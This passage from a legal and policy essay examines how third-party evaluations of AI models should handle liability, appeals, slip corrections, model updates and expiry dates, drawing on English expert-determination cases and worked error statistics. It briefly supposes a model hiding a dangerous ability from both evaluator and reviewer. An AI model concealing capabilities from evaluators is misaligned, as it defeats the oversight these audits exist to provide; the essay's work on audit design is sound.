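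The auditors in Arenson similarly argued that accountants would refuse to value shares if both the buyer and the seller could sue them. Lord Salmon wasn't persuaded, because the same auditors had willingly signed the flotation report, which exposed them to claims from every investor who relied on it. His answer is less convincing for AI. Investors can lose only what they paid for their shares, whereas a cyber-attack can cost its victims far more than anyone paid for the model.

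Lord Simon's objection to leaving people without a remedy still applies, though how much it matters depends on how binding the verdict is. An IVO's report doesn't bind the developer, which can reject its recommendations and contest a suspension at a hearing. If Congress made the IVO's findings final and extended the immunity to false alarms, a developer harmed by a careless mistake could get neither a review nor damages. Under the bill, people harmed by a danger the IVO missed are already in nearly that position, except that they may be able to sue the developer.

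The argument about insurance doesn't justify protecting dishonest IVOs. An honest evaluator can find insurance and stay in business even if a corrupt one has to pay for property it helped to destroy. Congress could extend the willful misconduct exception to property damage without deterring any evaluator it would want to license.

### Insurance, caps and fixed payments

Three substitutes for unlimited liability are a cap on damages, compulsory insurance and loss of licence. This table compares them for an evaluator that has $50 million of assets, earns a $2 million annual fee and carelessly failed to prevent a $20 billion incident.

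| Arrangement | Most the victims could collect from the evaluator or its insurer | Likely effect on the evaluator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unlimited liability, no insurance | $50 million (0.25% of the loss) | Extreme caution, or leaving the business |
| Liability capped at five years' fees | $10 million (0.05%) | A painful but survivable loss, and one it could probably insure |
| Liability capped at $500 million, with compulsory insurance for that amount | $500 million (2.5%) | Checks by an insurer, which has little past data for setting the premium |
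| Loss of licence only | Nothing | The end of its licensed work, even if it was careful |

None of these comes close to compensating the victims. Most of the money would have to come from the government or from the developer, which earned the revenue from the model and is much richer than the evaluator. Liability is still worth imposing on evaluators because it encourages them to be careful, and liability with a modest cap does this nearly as well as liability with an enormous one.

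A private contract for the 50-task test could go further and set a fixed payment for any careless error that changed the verdict. The evaluator would pay the customer for a wrong pass and the developer for a wrong fail, and neither recipient would have to wait for a disaster or prove how much it had lost. The evaluator should owe nothing for an honest warning about something outside the test, even if the warning was mistaken.

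The payment for a wrong pass has to be large enough to outweigh the fees an evaluator expects to lose by failing its client's model. For the evaluator in the last section, those fees were $600,000. If reviewers caught half of all careless passes, the payment would have to exceed $1.2 million.

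## Who may challenge a verdict, and how long it should stand

A fixed payment for a wrong pass does nothing unless somebody has the right to show that the pass was wrong. In a share sale, the buyer can usually challenge the accountant's price if it is too high, and the seller can if it is too low. Saidov describes expert determination as rooted entirely in the parties' contract, so normally only the parties can challenge the result, and they are usually the only people harmed if it is wrong.

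A verdict on an AI model can hurt people outside the contract between the evaluator and the developer. If an evaluator wrongly passes a model and criminals use it to shut down a hospital's computers, the patients had no right to contest the pass beforehand. The developer had that right but no reason to use it, because the pass was in its favor and developers contest only verdicts that block their models.

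Proposals for AI audits tend to let only the audited side challenge the findings. Brundage and colleagues would let the company correct factual errors in a draft, add evidence and respond to preliminary conclusions. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) would let the audited contributors or their managers appeal. A review board could then have a separate team repeat the audit. Under the FRONTIER Act, only the developer can ask for a hearing on an emergency order, and nobody can ask for one if the Secretary of Commerce decides not to issue an order.

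Developers need these protections, but if nobody else has similar ones, reviews will mostly release models and hardly ever stop them.

### Ten thousand verdicts

Suppose evaluators assess 10,000 models, 500 of them dangerous, and correctly judge 90% of the dangerous models and 90% of the safe ones. They would miss 50 dangerous models and wrongly block 950 safe ones.

Developers then appeal all 1,400 blocks. The reviewer is also right 90% of the time, makes mistakes independently of the evaluators, and makes the final decision. The reviewer releases 855 of the 950 safe models, which leaves 95 wrongly blocked. But the other 450 blocks were correct, and the reviewer overturns 45 of them. This raises the number of dangerous models that reach the public from the 50 that the evaluators missed to 95.

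| Verdicts reviewed | Dangerous models released | Safe models blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 50 | 950 |
| Blocks only | 95 | 95 |
| Passes only | 5 | 1,805 |
| All | 50 | 950 |
| All, with a third evaluator deciding when the first two disagree | 14 | 266 |

Reviewing only blocks cuts total mistakes from 1,000 to 190. But it adds one missed danger for every 19 wrong blocks it removes, so it is worthwhile only if missing a dangerous model costs less than 19 times as much as blocking a safe one. If a wrong block costs $205 million, as in the earlier example of a 45-day hold, the break-even point is about $3.9 billion. A missed model with a one-in-five chance of causing the $20 billion incident has an expected cost of $4 billion, which is above that point.

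A perfect reviewer of blocks would still leave the 50 missed models on the market, because nobody would ask the reviewer about them.

If the reviewer also examines passes, the totals return to 50 and 950. The reviewer now decides every case but is no more accurate than the evaluators, so the extra work only replaces their mistakes with the same number of new ones.

A review reduces both kinds of mistake only if the reviewer is more accurate or someone combines the verdicts instead of discarding the first. In the last row of the table, a third evaluator decides the 1,800 cases in which the first two disagree, and both kinds of mistake fall by 72%. This requires 11,800 extra evaluations.

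If a second evaluator reviews only blocks, a model is stopped only when both evaluators find it dangerous. Reviewing only passes means that both must find a model safe before it is released. Who may appeal therefore determines how cautious the system is, even if every evaluator is equally careful.

### Reviewers who make the same mistakes

These figures assume that the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the evaluator's. That probably won't be true if the reviewer and evaluator use the same tasks and agent program, because a model that hides an ability from the evaluator will probably hide it from the reviewer too.

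Suppose the reviewer is still right 90% of the time but repeats half of the evaluator's mistakes. Reviewing every pass would catch only 25 of the 50 missed models instead of 45. Reviewing every block would leave 475 safe models blocked instead of 95. If the reviewer repeated all of the evaluator's mistakes, review would change nothing.

Brundage and colleagues want a large and varied pool of auditors, partly because different methods make a single point of failure less likely. Using different methods is harder when verdicts are binding. A reviewer who follows the original instructions may repeat the evaluator's mistakes, but one who uses a different agent program is running a test the parties never agreed to. The parties can avoid this problem by agreeing, before the first test, on two sets of instructions and on what happens if the results differ.

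### Slips and second thoughts

Evaluators can correct some mistakes themselves, without a reviewer. English law on this comes mostly from construction adjudication. In *Bloor v Bowmer & Kirkland*, an adjudicator ordered Bowmer to pay its subcontractor, Bloor, £122,098, but forgot to subtract what Bowmer had already paid. According to Fenwick Elliott's *Bloor Construction (UK) Limited v Bowmer & Kirkland (London) Limited*, the adjudicator faxed his decision at 3.32pm and a corrected one at 5.53pm. The correction left Bowmer with nothing more to pay, so Bloor asked a court to enforce the original decision.

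Judge Toulmin refused. The contract didn't mention corrections, but he implied a term that let the adjudicator correct an accidental error or omission within a reasonable time and without prejudicing the other party, as CMS Law-Now's *Bloor Construction (UK) Ltd v Bowmer & Kirkland (London) Ltd 2* (2000) explains. One of his reasons was that courts can't correct such errors themselves, even when the errors cause obvious injustice.

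Saidov expects courts to imply a similar term in most contracts for expert determination, though he thinks "reasonable time" is too generous. The expert may correct a slip but not rethink the decision. In a later adjudication case, Mr Justice Akenhead said an adjudicator could correct simple arithmetical errors, swapped names and forgotten payments, but could not act on second thoughts (Building's *Fenwick Elliott discusses the adjudicator's jurisdiction*). Parliament has since added to the Construction Act a power to remove clerical or typographical errors (Mills & Reeve's *The slip rule and consequential corrections*).

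On these principles, an AI evaluator that reported 9 successes when it had marked 11 in its log could correct the total and turn the pass into a fail. It could not change the verdict if it reread two partial break-ins overnight and decided that it should have counted them. An evaluator that could change its mind would come under pressure from whichever side had lost, so the distinction applies even though the model is equally dangerous in both cases. Building Law Monthly's *Adjudicator Entitled to Correct Obvious Slip* adds that the power to correct slips should stay narrow because it gives parties another way to attack a decision.

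A developer that launched its model an hour after passing might invoke the rule against prejudice and argue that a correction would now harm it. The contract can prevent this by making the developer wait two working days after the verdict to launch, while everyone checks for slips.

### Models that change after the test

A correct verdict can also go out of date. A share valuation fixes the price on an agreed date, and once the shares are sold, later changes in their value hardly matter. An AI model stays on sale after its evaluation, so people keep relying on the old result.

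Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, measured how quickly audit results go out of date. AI models from five companies decided whether to invest in startups whose founders differed only in name and university. Of the four models in the September 2025 round, only one was still available to Facchini under the same name a year later. It still favoured founders from elite universities, but the effect was about a fifth smaller. Facchini concludes that a whole class of models shares the bias, but that each audit result applies to a particular date.

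The change was in bias when choosing startups, not in hacking ability, and a change of that size might not alter a verdict. Customers may not know when a model changes, which is more worrying. The companies promised between zero and six months' notice before retiring a model, and in the two cases Facchini could check, they gave less than promised. On 8 October 2026, Google announced in a changelog that it was sending requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash. The responses didn't reveal the switch, so a customer relying on an evaluation of the older model could have been using the newer one without knowing.

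A contract can limit a pass to one identified version and require the developer to report every change, but it shouldn't cancel the pass each time. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) includes a practitioner's warning against reassessing a system after every minor change. If updates are frequent, the evaluator might never finish reassessing.

*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, takes a more practical approach in which each piece of evidence comes with a list of the components it depends on, such as the model, its tools or its monitoring. A change to one component affects only the evidence that depends on it. The change may require just a note, a person's confirmation that the evidence still holds, or a new test.

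When Fable 5 returned to the market in July, for example, Anthropic had added a new safety filter but left the weights unchanged, according to Facchini. An evaluator would have needed to repeat any test of the safeguards, but a test of what the model could do without them would still have been valid.

Evaluators and developers will still disagree about which changes are big enough to matter. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus yet on what should trigger a new certification. The FRONTIER Act would give the Under Secretary of Commerce 180 days to write criteria for a "substantial modification", such as releasing a model's weights or adding a feature that requires a new risk assessment.

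### A better agent program

A verdict can also become misleading when the model hasn't changed. Suppose six months after the model passed with 9 successes, a researcher publishes a much better agent program. With it, the same model completes 20 of the 50 tasks, raising its score from 18% to 40%. This is very unlikely to be luck, because a model with a true rate of 20% would score that high only about once in 1,000 tests.

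The evaluator followed its instructions and counted correctly, so none of the usual grounds for challenging an expert would help a customer who wanted to cancel the pass. But nobody deciding whether to release the model now would rely on the old score.

The contract should therefore separate the finding from the permission to sell. The finding that the model completed 9 tasks with the named program can remain final, but the permission should last only while that finding reasonably indicates what attackers can do with the model. Withdrawing the permission wouldn't mean that the evaluator had been careless or that the developer's earlier sales had broken the contract.

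The seven-day supplemental reports that the U.S. House of Representatives text requires from an IVO come close to this. The better agent program would presumably count as new information that can trigger a report. An IVO must also send one if its earlier recommendations would no longer be adequate, or if the developer's account of its response has become inaccurate or misleading. All of these triggers count against the developer, so the duty partly makes up for a hearing process that only developers can use.

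The seven days start when the IVO reaches its conclusion, so an IVO can put off deciding without missing the deadline. The public may not hear about the conclusion, because developers must publish the IVO's regular reports but the bill doesn't extend that duty to supplemental ones. The next regular report could be six months away, and the developer would have another 30 days to publish it. Customers could therefore rely for almost seven months on a favourable report that the IVO had already withdrawn. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the supplemental report, but that wouldn't help a customer who was about to install the model.

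The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment without waiting for the IVO, because a significant change in risk is one of the grounds for ordering one. This would probably be the quickest official response to the 40% score.

However, the bill doesn't specify which finding prevails if the new assessment contradicts the original. If IVOs were as accurate as the invented evaluators and made mistakes independently, the two assessments would disagree in 18% of repeats. If they disagree about a dangerous capability, the developer should restrict the model until a third evaluator settles the disagreement.

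### Who may ask for a new test

Somebody has to bring the 40% score to official attention. The bill lets members of the public confidentially report a "critical safety incident", but the term mostly covers things that have already gone wrong, such as the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control. A researcher who has shown only that a model could do serious harm may have no incident to report. The Under Secretary must review every incident report from a developer but only "may" review reports from the public. The researcher could write to the IVO instead, but the bill doesn't require the IVO to answer.

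Fable 5 illustrates both the value and the danger of letting outsiders challenge a release. The suspension that followed another company's complaint began on 12 June, and Anthropic had restored access worldwide by 1 July (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* that it responded to the directive with new safeguards, so the complaint seems to have led to a real improvement. But a 19-day suspension of all its products could cost even the smallest developer that must hire an IVO under the FRONTIER Act about $87 million, so a competitor might be willing to pay for a weak complaint that had the same effect.

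The 10,000 verdicts show why the quality of a challenge matters. The evaluators passed 8,600 models, of which only 50 were dangerous. If outsiders could force a review of every pass, the reviewer would catch 45 dangerous models but block 855 safe ones. If challengers instead had to produce reproducible evidence, and they challenged 40 of the dangerous models and 200 of the safe ones, the reviewer would catch 36 dangerous models and block only 20 safe ones.

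A private contract can give outsiders this kind of right. Under an English statute of 1999, parties can let a named outsider, or a class of outsiders, enforce a term of their contract. The right should depend on what each challenger is likely to know and how they might misuse it:

| Challenger | Useful knowledge | Likely misuse | Suitable right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regulator | Confidential records and incident reports | Punishing or favouring a company | Order a new test at any time, with written reasons |
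| Customer | How the model behaves in daily use | Escaping a bad deal | Request a new test by submitting logs of the problem |
| Rival evaluator | Different tasks and methods | Discrediting a competitor | Request a new test by submitting a reproducible result, but not carry it out |
| Member of the public | Harm that nobody else has noticed | Sending many weak complaints | Receive a written answer by a fixed deadline |

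A request alone shouldn't stop sales. A specialist the parties chose in advance could spend up to three working days trying to reproduce the challenger's result. If the specialist reproduced it, the developer would restrict the model while the evaluator ran a new test.

The contract also needs protection against repeated complaints. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary can summarily reject a developer's second application to lift an emergency order if it presents no substantial new facts. The same rule would work well for people who challenge a pass.

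### Expiry dates

New evidence can reopen a verdict only if someone looks for it. An expiry date forces the evaluator to look, even if no outsider is interested in the model. Six months would be a reasonable limit on how long a pass lasts, since the FRONTIER Act already requires IVOs to report at least that often. New York City lets employers rely on a bias audit of a hiring tool for up to a year, which seems too long for a test of hacking ability. *R-BED* also allows a review date before the expiry date, so that the evaluator has time to finish a new test before the old result lapses.

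Frequent testing will also produce false alarms. If a model with a true rate of 15% takes the 50-task test every six months for two years, it has a 79% chance of passing each test but only a 39% chance of passing all four. It would probably lose its pass even though it never changed and was always below the limit. A model with a true rate of 22%, however, would have only about a 1% chance of passing all four by luck. The parties can reduce false alarms by combining the results of earlier tests with the new ones, provided that the model, the tasks and the agent program are the same.

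With an expiry date, a developer could also lose its pass because its evaluator was late. That might needlessly interrupt work at a hospital that relied on the model. The contract could extend the pass by 30 days if the developer had asked for a new test on time and nobody had produced evidence of a new danger.

A fail shouldn't expire in the same way, because otherwise the developer could wait and hope for better luck. It should stand until the developer substantially changes the model or its safeguards, or someone shows that the test was faulty.

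None of this helps once a developer has published a model's weights, so the parties should require a lower score before publication, such as no more than 4 successes out of 50.
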